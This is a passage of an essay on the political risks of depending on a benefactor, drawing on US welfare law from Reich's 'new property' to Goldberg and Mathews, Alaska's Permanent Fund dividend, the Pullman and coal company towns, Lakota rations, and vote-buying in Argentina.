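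Even if people lost no money by leaving their jobs, Gourevitch's objection to basic income would remain, because they would still need employers for what is valuable in work itself. A nurse with an ample basic income could resign without going hungry, but she would still need a hospital to practise intensive care. In Cockburn's summary, Gourevitch thinks that only greater worker control of the means of production would solve this. On Goodin's conditions, a hospital could exploit her attachment to nursing only if she needed the work and had few other hospitals to choose from. Someone who works mainly for companionship depends less on an employer, because they could find it elsewhere, for example in a choir.

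### Four questions about any benefactor

Goodin's conditions, together with the problems of collusion and exit costs, suggest four questions to ask wherever people live on support that someone else controls. A fully reassuring answer to any one of them would mean that the dependence could not be exploited, but most real answers are only partly reassuring.

1. **Could the recipients impose a comparable loss on the benefactor?** Grantley's residents could spoil the foundation's annual report, which is trivial next to losing their income.
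2. **What would they lose if the support stopped, and do they need it?** Include anything besides money that they could not reasonably be expected to give up.
3. **Where else could they get it, and how costly and uncertain would the change seem to them?** Several providers that would turn away the same person count as one for that person.
4. **Who can reduce the support, attach conditions to it or stop it, and who could make them restore it?** A caseworker may have no choice while a legislator or funder has a great deal.

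## Support by legal right and support by favour

Lawton's residents have a statutory claim to their income, so they can ask a court to make the provider pay. Real recipients may have less protection, either because officials and judges treat support as a favour or because a legislature can rewrite the statute. American lawyers have argued about both problems since the early 1960s, when Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, asked what would happen to people's independence as government benefits replaced private wealth.

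### Reich's "new property"

Reich (1964), in *The New Property*, used "largess" for everything of value that government hands out, which includes much more than welfare. Doctors needed licences, weapons makers depended on defence contracts, and New York taxi owners needed medallions, which cost little from the city but resold for over $20,000. Reich estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of American workers, including those in the defence industries, got their main income from government. Many people had no choice about relying on government largess. For example, the taxes that paid for Social Security, the public pension, took money that workers might otherwise have saved.

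Reich thought that savings and a pension put people in very different positions, even if they provide the same income. A property owner does not have to explain what she does with her property, and an official who wants to interfere must justify himself, whereas someone who lives on largess has to show that she deserves to keep it. Reich quoted a maxim from the time of the US Constitution, that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

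Judges defended the government's power over benefits in several overlapping ways. They distinguished rights from privileges. Officials might have to hold a hearing before revoking a right, but they could withdraw a "mere privilege" without notice. Under what Reich called the gratuity principle, a benefit was a gift, and the state, like a private donor, could stop giving whenever it liked. Judges then inferred that a government free to withhold a benefit could grant it on any terms, because the whole power includes its parts.

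In *Wilkie v. O'Connor*, a New York case from 1941, officials refused welfare to an old man because he insisted on sleeping in a barn in a pile of rags. He claimed a right to live as he pleased. The judges accepted that he might enjoy living there, that it might not be harming his health, and that the pioneers had slept in beds no better than his, but they noted that the pioneers had not asked the public to support them. The court wrote that "one would admire his independence if he were not so dependent," and held that he had to stop sleeping in the barn if he wanted welfare.

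The inference that someone free to withhold a benefit may also attach conditions to it resembles the non-worseness claim that Grantley's trustees might make about their discretionary support. If the trustees closed their foundation, every resident would lose her income whatever she had said about them, so nobody would gain by keeping quiet. But if they can stop one resident's income while continuing her neighbours', they can make her silence a condition of keeping it. The power to close the foundation does not include this power. Reich cited a 1960 note in the *Harvard Law Review* that called imposing such conditions "a distinct exercise of power which must find its own justification".

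By 1963 the US Supreme Court had begun to limit the conditions states could attach to benefits when those conditions affected constitutional rights. In 1958 it held that California could not deny people a tax exemption because of their political speech, since this would deter them as a fine would. South Carolina refused unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist who had turned down a job requiring work on Saturday, her sabbath. The Court ruled in 1963 that this burdened her religion just as a fine for Saturday worship would.

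These decisions would probably not have helped the man in the barn, because he was defending a way of life rather than a recognised constitutional right. The Constitution also did not help Edward Barsky, a New York surgeon who spent six months in jail for refusing to give a congressional committee the records of an anti-fascist refugee organisation. New York then suspended his medical licence for another six months, although none of the evidence concerned his work as a doctor. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension in 1954.

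Officials could also get more from recipients than any rule required. Reich quotes a report on Chicago in which two investigators woke a mother and her children at three in the morning and pushed past her son, looking for an absent father. They came back a few weeks later at one in the morning. The Constitution restricts searches of people's homes, but a mother who feared losing her only income could hardly demand a warrant.

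Reich wanted legislatures to attach only conditions relevant to a benefit's purpose, to narrow officials' discretion and to require fair hearings, but he doubted that this would be enough. He argued that unemployment pay, public assistance and old-age pensions should become rights, which officials could take away only as a last resort. If public policy required taking a benefit from someone who had done nothing wrong, he thought the government should perhaps compensate her, as it does when it takes land for a road.

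Reich argued that American land, like welfare, began as grants from governments, often with conditions. He was answering the objection that welfare money, unlike an owner's land, belongs to the taxpayers. The Homestead Act of 1862, for example, gave land to people who settled and cultivated it. Governments later left owners largely alone because secure ownership was useful to society, and Reich thought secure benefits would be useful in the same way.

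### Ephram Nestor's pension

For Reich, the most important decision about largess was *Flemming v. Nestor*. Ephram Nestor emigrated from Bulgaria in 1913 and belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939. He and his employers paid into Social Security for about nineteen years, and he qualified for a pension in 1955. But a 1954 law ended the pensions of people deported on certain grounds, including past membership in the party. The government deported Nestor in 1956, stopped his pension and sent the notice to his wife, who had stayed in the United States.

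In 1960 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four, holding that Nestor had no "accrued property right" in his pension. The Court thought a Social Security pension was unlike an annuity bought under a contract, because the pension depends on a worker's earnings record and not on how much tax he has paid. Congress had also reserved the right to alter or repeal any part of the scheme, and the Court thought Congress needed that freedom because nobody can predict economic conditions decades ahead.

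Due process still gave Nestor some protection against arbitrary treatment by the government. But he would have had to show that the law was "utterly lacking in rational justification", and the Court could think of two justifications. Pensioners who live abroad do not spend their money in the United States, and Congress might reasonably not want to support people deported for the reason Nestor was. It did not matter whether Congress had actually considered pensioners' spending.

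The Court was right that pensions need some flexibility. A legislature that could never reduce a promised pension might be unable to cope with an ageing population, and might promise less in the first place. But Nestor's loss had very little to do with changing economic conditions. Congress had singled out a small, unpopular group for something that was lawful when they did it. Reich objected that the Court had not weighed this policy against the security of millions of other pensioners. (Treaties did not reliably protect the rations of Native American nations from Congress either.)

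### Hearings before the money stops

Ten years later, the Court moved some way towards Reich's view. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, twenty New Yorkers complained that officials had stopped or were about to stop their welfare payments without a proper hearing. Juan DeJesus, for example, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he said he did not take drugs. The city responded to the lawsuits by promising seven days' notice and letting recipients send a written statement to a senior official, but they still could not appear in person at a hearing until after the payments had stopped.

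Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that a hearing after payments had stopped was too late. A person on welfare has nothing else to live on while she waits, and having to look for food makes it harder for her to challenge the decision. The city had to let her speak to the official who would decide her case, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she could get one. The official had to be impartial and give reasons. Brennan described welfare as a "statutory entitlement" for people who qualified, and in a footnote citing Reich he suggested that it might be more realistic to regard welfare as property than as a gratuity.

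Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, found it hard to believe that a promise of charity could be someone's property while the government denied that she qualified for it. He pointed out that the state would have to keep paying some people it owed nothing and would never recover the money. He also thought the decision would hurt the poor, because officials who found it difficult to remove people would take longer to admit them.

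The Court refused to extend the same protection to disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had consulted George Eldridge's doctor and a psychiatric consultant and decided that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing before his payments stopped, but could have a hearing only afterwards. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), a ruling that reprints the decision, sets out the three factors that the Court weighed:

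1. what the person stands to lose,
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would help,
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

On the first factor, the Court reasoned that a disabled worker might have other resources, and could apply for welfare if he became poor enough. It also considered doctors' reports more reliable than the evidence in a typical welfare dispute, and thought giving everyone a hearing would cost too much. Brennan, now dissenting, pointed out that after the benefits stopped, a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, they had lost their furniture, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

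The first factor, as the Court applied it, is close to Emerson's definition of dependence. According to the legal publisher FindLaw, the test is still an important standard for disputes about government benefits. The test could work badly for people who are comfortable but wholly dependent. A Lawton resident with a generous income does not seem to need a hearing urgently, and she would have to persuade the judge that she would have nothing once the income stopped.

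### When the legislature changes the rule

Suppose a Lawton clerk stops a woman's income because he has confused her with someone who moved away. She can show her papers at a hearing and get the income back. If the legislature repeals the statute that grants the income, her papers are useless, because a hearing can establish only what the rule is and whether she meets it. Goodin argues that welfare officials need not have discretion, which applies to the clerk, but the legislature can still change the rule.

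Congress used that freedom in 1996. Most of the plaintiffs in *Goldberg* had relied on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, under which states had to help every eligible family and the federal government shared the cost, however many families there were. Congress replaced it with a fixed annual grant to each state, and a clause in the new law provided that it did not entitle any individual or family to assistance. A state could now turn away a poor family because the money had run out. States still had to explain how people could appeal, and a state's own law might create an entitlement.

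Judges occasionally overrule a legislature that has taken benefits away. In the early 1970s Congress denied food stamps to households whose members were not all related to one another. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1973, after finding evidence that Congress had wanted to exclude hippies, and held that a wish to harm an unpopular group was not a legitimate reason. Nestor might have won if the Court had viewed his case the same way. But a legislature that reduces everyone's benefits to save money has an obvious legitimate reason, so a challenge will rarely succeed.

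Nearly fifty years after Reich's article, David Super (2013) concluded in *A New New Property* that it had led to a revolution in procedure but had not achieved its main aim of making people on government assistance as secure as landowners. Super calls procedural rights "largely ineffectual", especially for people on low incomes, and points to repeated cuts in programmes for the poor. His assessment may be too harsh, since appeals often overturned the Australian welfare sanctions that Goodin discussed. But those appeals corrected mistakes under the existing rules, whereas Super is also concerned with cuts to the programmes themselves.

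Super argues that judges should treat subsistence benefits as property under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires the government to compensate owners for what it takes. If compensation had to match the loss, a legislature would save nothing by cutting a benefit. Recipients would be much more secure, but voters who later wanted to fund schools or hospitals instead would have to find the money elsewhere.

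### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982, and few public payments look more like a right. Almost everyone who has lived in the state for a full year receives the same amount, whether rich or poor, working or not. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's income from oil and other minerals. According to Justice Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, the formula for the dividend has hardly changed since it began:

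1. take 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the last five years,
2. transfer half of the result to a separate dividend account,
3. divide the money in that account by the number of eligible residents.

In 2016 the formula for Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend called for a transfer of about $1.362 billion. The legislature approved it, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed all but $695.65 million. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but they did not hold one. Each eligible resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000.

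State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the statute transferred the money automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. But the legislature had voted on the transfer every year since 1982, apparently because it feared an automatic transfer would be unconstitutional. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a special purpose in advance, because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to keep control of spending.

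Voters had made an exception in 1976, when they amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into the fund. The amendment also sent the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski read those words as letting a statute commit the income to dividends permanently, but Winfree and the other justices held that the exception covered money going into the fund, not money coming out. The legislature therefore has to approve the transfer each year, and the governor can veto it.

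The principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund is much safer than the dividends Alaskans receive from it. Nobody can spend the principal without a constitutional amendment, but residents would get no dividend in a year when the legislature failed to approve one. Anyone drafting a constitutional guarantee for income from AI would have to decide whether to protect the payments as well as the fund.

The gap between the formula and the payment has since grown. White (2026) reports in *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* that residents received a $1,000 dividend and $200 in energy relief in 2026. Keithley (2026) estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that the formula would have paid roughly $3,900 each, and that the state kept about $1.8 billion in total. Keithley campaigns against the cuts, but his two figures are consistent. A shortfall of $2,700 each would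 total $1.8 billion for about 670,000 people, and Alaska has about 740,000 residents.

A payment that goes to everybody can be easier to cut than one might expect, because some people have much less reason than others to defend it. Losing $2,700 takes about 9 per cent of a $30,000 income but less than 1 per cent of a $300,000 income, and someone with the higher income might well prefer that loss to an income tax. Visitors also lose nothing when the dividend is cut. Using a 2026 study from the University of Alaska, Keithley calculates that raising $1 billion by cutting dividends takes $860 million from Alaskan households. A sales tax that rose during the tourist season could raise the same amount while taking only $680 million from them.

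The cuts helped to pay for the state government, and everyone's dividend fell by the same amount. An Alaskan's dividend did not depend on whether she supported the governor, so she had nothing to gain by flattering him. The law would also make favouritism difficult. Alaska's original plan would have paid larger dividends to people who had lived there longer, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for denying residents equal protection.

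The dividend can therefore be withdrawn, but it puts little pressure on any individual Alaskan to comply. Most Alaskans also do not live on it. A financial adviser quoted by White suggested dividing the 2026 payment into equal thirds for spending, saving and splurging. People who relied on such a fund for their whole living would find it far harder to lose two thirds of the amount set by the formula.

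### Food benefits in the 2025 shutdown

About 42 million Americans, roughly one in eight, buy food with help from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the successor to food stamps. Their payments stopped at the beginning of November 2025 because Congress had failed to agree on a budget, mainly over a dispute about health-insurance subsidies. Much of the federal government had been closed since 1 October. No official had found the recipients ineligible, and Congress had not repealed the programme.

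Earlier shutdowns had not interrupted food benefits. The Department of Agriculture had a reserve of several billion dollars, but said it could not lawfully use the money for regular payments. States, cities and charities sued. On 31 October a federal judge in Rhode Island, John McConnell, ordered the department to use the reserve, and another in Massachusetts found that the suspension was probably unlawful. The reserve was too small to cover the whole month, so the government offered partial payments.

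On 6 November McConnell ordered the department to find the rest of the money, and some states began making full payments the next day. That evening Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson of the Supreme Court paused his order while an appeals court considered it. The department then told states to undo any full payments they had made. The shutdown ended on 12 November, before the Supreme Court ruled on whether McConnell was right.

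States pay households on different days, so some families waited up to about two weeks while others had no delay. Recipients eventually got their full November benefits, and the first judges had acted within days. But families with no savings still had to find food in the meantime, and they could have done nothing to settle the argument over health insurance. Brennan had required hearings before payments stopped because back pay comes too late for someone with nothing else to live on. A hearing would not have helped these families, because nobody disputed that they qualified.

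## Company towns and Native American reservations

The government shutdown of 2025 interrupted families' food benefits, but the federal government was not usually their landlord and employer as well. American companies that built whole towns for their workers were both, and on Native American reservations in the late nineteenth century, federal agents controlled food, schools, police and permission to travel.

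### Pullman, Illinois

In 1880 Pullman's Palace Car Company, which built railway carriages and ran sleeping cars, bought land near Chicago for a factory and a town. The economist Richard Ely's 1885 magazine article *Pullman* described a healthy, attractive town of about 8,000 residents. Even the cheapest flats had running water and gas. Rents were about three-fifths of Chicago's, wages matched those nearby, and seven residents in a thousand died each year, compared with fifteen in the rest of the township. Injured men usually stayed on full pay. Unskilled labourers on $1.30 a day still struggled after paying rent.

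The Pullman company owned every building in its town and would not sell anyone a plot. It allowed one bar, in the hotel, and left its church empty rather than accept the $2,000 a year that the Presbyterians offered. Taylor, who uses Pullman as his example of charity without competition, adds that the company inspected homes for cleanliness. It could end any lease on ten days' notice without giving a reason. About three-quarters of the town's workers were employed by the company, so a man who annoyed it could lose his job and his home within two weeks.

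Ely spent ten days looking for a resident who would criticise the town in print under his own name, and found nobody. The men believed that company spies were watching them. To get people talking, he went from one shoemaker to another about the buttons on his wife's boots. He heard about a Baptist minister who had publicly defended an evicted family, and whose congregation then gradually left. The company had discouraged some men from setting up a mutual insurance fund, and a woman from founding a charity, since a charity might suggest that Pullman had paupers.

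Ely could not prove that the spies existed or that the company had turned the Baptists against their minister. Even without proof, the notice clause in their leases gave residents reason to be careful. Ely called the system "benevolent, well wishing feudalism" during good years, when most skilled workers told him they were fairly satisfied with their pay.

The good years ended with the depression of 1893. According to *The Pullman Strike*, part of the report of the United States Strike Commission, a federal inquiry, the company cut wages by an average of 25 per cent between September 1893 and May 1894 but did not reduce rents. Based on figures in *The Strike at Pullman*, the testimony of company president Pullman and second vice-president Wickes, the average shop worker had earned about $51 a month in the year before the cuts. A five-room cottage had cost $17 a month when Ely visited. If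 the rent was still the same, a 25 per cent wage cut would have reduced the money left after rent by more than a third, from $34 to about $21. Many workers also lost hours. One man, Coombs, earned only $346 in a year because the company had little more than half-time work for him.

Thomas Wickes, Pullman's vice-president, testified that the company had taken contracts at a total loss of about $52,000 to keep the shops open, and had increased its workforce there from 1,100 to nearly 3,300. The United States Strike Commission thought the company had done this mainly for its own benefit, partly to keep rents coming in. The commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company* records that dividends rose from $2.52 million to $2.88 million in the year to July 1894, while wages fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million. Wickes's testimony is consistent with these figures, because the company's main business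 was running sleeping cars, and it could prosper while its factory lost money. But a company paying those dividends could have afforded to lower the rents.

The company replied, in a statement printed in the *U. S. Strike Commission Report*, that renting homes and employing workmen were "in no way tied together". George Pullman pointed out that only a third of the shop workers were company tenants, and that 563 workers owned homes elsewhere. He also said that the rents brought in less than 4 per cent a year on what the houses had cost. The commission found that the rents were 20 to 25 per cent higher than those for similar homes nearby, leaving aside the town's beauty and sanitation. It also found that workers were afraid to move out because they believed the company favoured its tenants when work was slack.

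In May 1894 a committee of workers asked the company to restore the old wages. It refused, and the workers went on strike. The company also refused arbitration, since George Pullman thought no outsider's opinion could change the fact that the contracts were losing money. Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike* describes what followed. The American Railway Union boycotted trains with Pullman cars, which disrupted interstate rail traffic. President Grover Cleveland called in the army, and the union's leader, Eugene Debs, went to jail for ignoring a court order to end the disruption.

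The commission concluded that conditions in the town enabled managers "to repress that sort of independence which leads to labor organizations". In 1884 Ely could not find one open critic, but ten years later most of the workforce walked out. Blau's point that providers lose power by using it may help explain the change, because each wage cut left the workers with less to lose. They also had an ally in the railway union, which could hurt the company in ways that its tenants could not.

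The attorney general of Illinois sued to take away the Pullman company's charter. In *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co.*, decided in October 1898 with three judges dissenting, the Supreme Court of Illinois held that a charter to make railway cars did not include the power to own a town. The company argued that it had to build houses because there were hardly any nearby. The majority replied that private builders and shopkeepers would soon have come and competed for the workers' business. They accepted that the company might have meant well and did not ask whether it had treated its tenants badly. They thought it was against public policy for one corporation to own all of a town's streets, schools, churches and shops, however it behaved.

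### Coal camps

The Illinois judges accepted that a remote mine might need to house its workers. Boyd's *The Company Town* reports that 65 to 80 per cent of miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns in the early 1920s, compared with 10 to 20 per cent in most of the Midwest. Mining companies rented out the houses, ran the stores and hired the police. Their leases usually let them evict tenants on five days' notice, and many leases barred non-employees from living in or entering company houses.

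Many companies also issued scrip, tokens or paper that miners could draw before payday. According to *Scrip*, an entry in the West Virginia encyclopedia e-WV, scrip was usually valid only at the company store, and independent traders bought it for less than its face value. Lou Athey writes that the operators claimed scrip taught miners sound credit habits, whereas investigators in 1925 concluded that it encouraged poor budgeting.

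In *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, the economist Price Fishback (1986) used company records and government surveys and found that miners were generally not in debt to the store. Scrip was an advance on wages, and on payday miners received the rest of their pay in cash. Store prices were usually similar to those at independent stores nearby. A 1922 federal survey found higher prices in some districts, but only by 4.2 per cent in southern West Virginia and 7 per cent in Alabama.

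Fishback argued that mines had to compete for workers. A miner who thought the store too expensive could move to another mine, and one operator cut his prices "to the bone" to attract men during a boom. At the Stonega mines in Virginia, between 16 and 37 per cent of the recruits who arrived on transport from elsewhere left without doing any work, often for other mines. In a later article, quoted in the essay *Unfettered*, Fishback adds that miners left their jobs about as often as factory workers did, and that company rents were similar to or lower than those in many cities. Companies with unusually good sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4 per cent less, so miners apparently gave up some wages for better facilities.

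In his own research, Boyd compared food prices across whole districts rather than between neighbouring stores, and found that they were up to 15 per cent lower where few miners lived in company towns. After adjusting for those prices, incomes were about 70 per cent higher in a district like Illinois. Boyd infers that miners moved easily within a district but not between districts, which would have limited how far competition reached. Unions were also much stronger in Illinois, and Fishback, in *Soft coal, hard choices*, credits both unions and competition with raising wages, so the income gap does not prove that company towns made miners poor. Boyd agrees that company towns were less exploitative than many writers have assumed.

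Competition between mines protected miners much less against eviction than against high store prices. Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have?* (2024) points out that a miner who spoke out could lose both his job and his house, and that companies in coal country commonly evicted workers who tried to organise. A mine that overcharged for flour would lose workers to neighbouring mines, but if those mines all evicted union members too, a union member would be no safer from eviction after moving.

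Fishback argued that companies owned houses partly so that strikers could not stay in them and keep out new workers. He doubted that this was the main purpose, because strikes happened everywhere, while company housing was common only in remote, fast-growing coalfields. He may well be right about why companies built the houses, but miners could still lose them in a strike. The LPE Project's *Coalminers and Coordination Rights* describes a dispute near Pittsburgh in which mine operators fired and evicted union miners, who moved with their families into tents in a field close to their old homes. The miners went back into the mine housing and persuaded many of the replacements to stop work, so they could still affect the mine's output after losing their homes.

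Prices and turnover cannot measure political control. In Logan County, West Virginia, coal operators paid for the sheriff's deputies, who kept union organisers out. A miner there might have paid a fair price for his groceries and still been unable to invite an organiser to his house. Fishback's evidence that miners could leave is strong, but it concerns the terms on which they could get another job, so we can learn little from it about what they could safely say while they stayed.

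### Rations on reservations

Miners had moved to the camps for wages. The Lakota, the western branch of the people American officials called the Sioux, had lived largely by hunting buffalo before they received rations. The Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868) reserved what is now western South Dakota for them, including the Black Hills, and let them hunt over a wider area as long as there were enough buffalo. It also promised a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day for four years to everyone over the age of four who settled on the reservation.

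Luther Standing Bear, a Lakota writer, recalled in *My People the Sioux* (1928) that some families at first emptied the government's flour rations on the ground and kept the sacks. A government agent could hardly control people by threatening to withhold food they threw away. But by 1883 commercial hunters had destroyed the northern buffalo herd. Nick Estes, a historian and citizen of the Lower Brule Sioux Tribe, argues in *Our History Is the Future* (2019) that the destruction was part of the military campaign against the Plains nations, because people who could not hunt would have to come in to the agencies, the government posts that gave out food.

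In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to stop Georgia from imposing its laws on them. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and did not live on federal food. Chief Justice John Marshall nevertheless called tribes "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". He held that the Court could not hear the case because the Cherokee were not a foreign state.

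By 1886, when the Court decided *United States v. Kagama*, many Native nations relied on the government "largely for their daily food". The justices admitted that federal policy had caused much of the nations' weakness, but they treated that weakness as a reason to give Congress more power over them. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), a Kiowa leader tried to stop the government from breaking up his people's reservation. An 1867 treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to agree to any sale, and fewer than that had agreed. The Court held that Congress could override the treaty and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, as a guardian should.

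Congress had already used the Lakota's need for food to get their land. An army expedition found gold in the Black Hills in 1874, and the next year the Lakota refused to sell the hills for $6 million. In June 1876, Lakota and Cheyenne fighters defeated George Custer at the Little Bighorn. Seven weeks later, in August, Congress passed a law that came to be called "sell or starve", which cut off food to the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills and their hunting rights outside the reservation. The four years of rations promised in the treaty had run out, so Congress could treat any further food as a gift.

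The 1868 treaty, like the Kiowa one, required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men. Federal commissioners collected signatures from about 10 per cent, and Congress turned the agreement into law anyway in February 1877. We cannot tell how many men signed because of the rations, since the army was also at war with other Lakota bands and was seizing guns and horses from people at the agencies.

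The 1877 agreement promised each Sioux person a daily ration of a pound and a half of beef and a pound of flour and corn, until the Sioux could support themselves, as part of the payment for the Black Hills. But the same article let the government stop the rations of children between 6 and 14 who did not attend school regularly, once there was a school, and of able-bodied adults who would not work, once they had land fit for farming.

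Officials then used rations to control other parts of life. Under Interior Department rules issued in 1883, a man who took part in the Sun Dance, a central religious ceremony of the Plains nations, could lose his rations for up to ten days, and for up to thirty if he did it again. In 1893 Congress authorised the department to withhold rations, clothing and annuities (yearly treaty payments, often for land) from parents who kept their children out of school. A 2022 Interior Department report, written under Bryan Newland, then the head of Indian Affairs, lists this among the methods the government used to fill its boarding schools. Congress later forbade agents to withhold food to make parents send their children to schools outside the reservation.

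People who grew their own food were harder to control through rations. Hopi farmers at Oraibi, Arizona, had their own corn and resisted federal plans for schooling and land. In 1894 the government sent cavalry, arrested nineteen men and imprisoned them on Alcatraz. Where people did rely on rations, an agent could pressure them without calling for soldiers.

Administrators tended to describe rations as a dole that made people idle. In 1901 William Jones, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, listed rations and annuities among the obstacles to self-support. He also removed people he considered able to work from the ration rolls. He could point to the 1877 agreement, under which the Sioux were eventually expected to support themselves. But the government owed the rations as payment for land it had already taken, and a buyer cannot stop paying because the seller has become idle. When a Lakota mother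 lost rations for keeping her seven-year-old home from school, she lost part of that payment.

When the Sioux sued over the Black Hills, government lawyers argued that the rations had been payment for the land. In 1974, Congress barred the government from deducting the cost of the food from any award. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the promise of rations showed Congress had tried to pay a fair price. The government had created the need for the food by taking away the Sioux's hunting grounds and confining them to land that could not feed them. The Court also declined to follow *Lone Wolf*, where it had presumed that Congress acted in good faith.

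Justice William Rehnquist, the only justice to dissent from the result, objected that Congress had improperly reopened a case the Sioux had lost in 1942, and that the majority was judging the 1870s by the views of recent historians. The award was $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus interest that brought the total above $100 million. The Sioux tribes have refused the money because they want the land back and do not accept that it was ever for sale. The fund has since grown to more than $1 billion, while some of the reservations are among the poorest places in the country.

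### Leaving, and the need to stay

A Pullman worker could move to a neighbouring village, though he risked losing his place in the queue for work, and a miner could usually find another mine. A Lakota family needed a pass to leave the reservation and had to be at the agency when officials gave out food. In 1879 a federal judge in Nebraska freed Standing Bear, a Ponca chief whom the army had arrested for leaving Indian Territory to bury his son in his homeland. The judge ruled that he was a person under the law and could challenge his detention. But few people could use that right, since anyone who left would lose their rations and usually had no other land to live on.

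The two kinds of provider also differed in whether they had caused people's need for them. George Pullman had not caused his workers' need for wages, and in 1884 he could plausibly make the non-worseness claim that his town was better than anything they could afford in Chicago. The United States could not defend "sell or starve" in the same way, because it had helped destroy the Lakota's earlier livelihood. To be fair, it would have to compare the rations with the buffalo and the land rather than with having nothing.

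Companies also needed the labour of the people they supplied. A strike closed Pullman's shops for almost three months, and miners could stop coal production by refusing to work. The government wanted the Lakota's land and had little use for their labour. The Lakota could only refuse to sign an agreement ceding the land, and Congress took it anyway.

People on some reservations also starved, which is a separate harm from dependence. In the winter of 1883–84 supplies failed on the Blackfeet reservation in Montana, where the buffalo had just disappeared. A Blackfeet man called Almost-a-Dog cut a notch in a stick for each death, 555 by the usual account. In 1889 federal negotiators persuaded the Sioux to give up about half of their remaining land, assuring them that doing so would not affect their rations. Soon afterwards the government cut the yearly beef supply at Pine Ridge, one of the Lakota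 agencies, by a million pounds. Charles Eastman, a Dakota doctor who arrived there in 1890, wrote in *From the Deep Woods to Civilization* (1916) that people had too little to eat and that officials ignored their protests.

More food would have prevented many of those deaths, but it would also have given the agents more to withhold when they wanted to punish dancers or put pressure on parents. They had that power even in years when the beef arrived on time.

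## Benefits exchanged for votes and loyalty

The United States could take the Lakota's land without their consent, but a politician who hands out food usually needs the votes of the people who receive it, however poor they are. *Clientelism* means giving benefits to particular people in exchange for political support. *Harvesting Rainfall*, a summary from the poverty research centre J-PAL, cites a survey in which 10.7 per cent of Brazilians said someone had offered them a benefit for their vote in 2014.

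Suppose Rosa, who lives in a small Argentine town, cannot afford her son's asthma medicine.

1. A *broker*, a neighbour who works for a political party, hears that the boy is ill.
2. The broker gets Rosa the medicine and makes sure she knows which party paid for it.
3. After the election, the broker finds out or guesses how Rosa voted.
4. If Rosa voted for the party, the broker helps her again. If not, the broker turns her away the next time she asks.

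If nobody checked how Rosa voted, the medicine would be a gift. She has no money to pay for it, but she can comply with the giver's wishes, and Blau thought people in her position usually had nothing else left to offer.

Under a programme that pays everyone who meets a published rule, Rosa would keep her payments even if she voted for the opposition. This would be true even if the programme had conditions, such as sending children to school, and even if the government had introduced it to win votes.

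### Checking on a secret vote

Parties buy votes even where a secret ballot ought to make this kind of exchange impossible. Rosa could take the medicine and vote as she liked, and a party that expected her to do so would not bother to help. In *Perverse Accountability*, Stokes (2005) tried to explain why parties buy votes anyway. Under *perverse accountability*, parties reward or punish individual people for how they voted, whereas normally voters use the next election to reward or punish politicians for what they have done.

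In Argentina, many brokers had lived among the same voters for years. One party organiser claimed to know that a neighbour had voted the wrong way if he couldn't look you in the eye on election day. Each party printed its own ballot papers, which listed only its candidates. Voters could pick one up inside the booth, but an organiser in Córdoba described giving people theirs in the taxi to the polling station and putting them straight into the queue so they had no time to swap it. In a 2003 survey, 37 per cent of respondents thought party workers could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted, a belief that could make them careful even if it was wrong.

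Stokes modelled the exchange as a game repeated at every election, in which a voter whom the party catches cheating never receives anything again. When the researchers asked a Peronist organiser how she treated such people, she replied: "He's dead. He died, forever." In the model, a voter who prefers another party will still sell her vote if

cost of voting against her preference ≤ *b* × *pβ* / (1 − *β* + *pβ*)

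Here *b* is the benefit's value to the voter, *p* is the chance that the party finds out if she cheats, and *β* is how much she values a benefit at the next election compared with the same benefit now. Suppose *b* is 10 and *β* is 0.8. If the party always finds out, she will sell her vote if she loses no more than 8 by doing so. If the party finds out only one time in four, the limit is still 5, so even quite poor monitoring can work. If it never finds out, the limit is zero, and the party can buy only people who don't mind who wins.

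The survey evidence mostly supports the model. Stokes and her colleagues interviewed 1,920 voters about two months after Argentina's 2001 election. Among those on low incomes, 12 per cent said they had received goods from a party, usually food, and about a fifth of these recipients said this had influenced their vote. The true figures may be higher, since 44 per cent of all respondents said parties had handed out goods in their neighbourhood but only 7 per cent admitted receiving any. Stokes estimated that the poorest voters had a 13 per cent chance of receiving something and being influenced by it, compared with 0.2 per cent for the richest. The poorest voters' chance fell to 7 per cent if they had picked up their ballots in the booth rather than getting them from a party worker.

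The model also predicts that parties will not give gifts to loyal supporters, who would vote for them anyway. Consistent with this, people who had received goods were less likely than others to rate the Peronists "very good". But nearly 60 per cent of these recipients rated the party "good", and Peronist sympathisers were more likely than other people to receive something. The political scientist Simeon Nichter later suggested that parties often reward their own supporters for turning out, and a broker can check turnout by standing outside the polling station. If so, the handouts may have changed fewer people's choice of party than Stokes's account implies.

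A party with no local network has much less chance of enforcing an exchange. Shortly before Peru's 1985 election, one such party opened a soup kitchen in a working-class district of Lima. The free food did not win over residents, who correctly predicted that the kitchen would close after the election.

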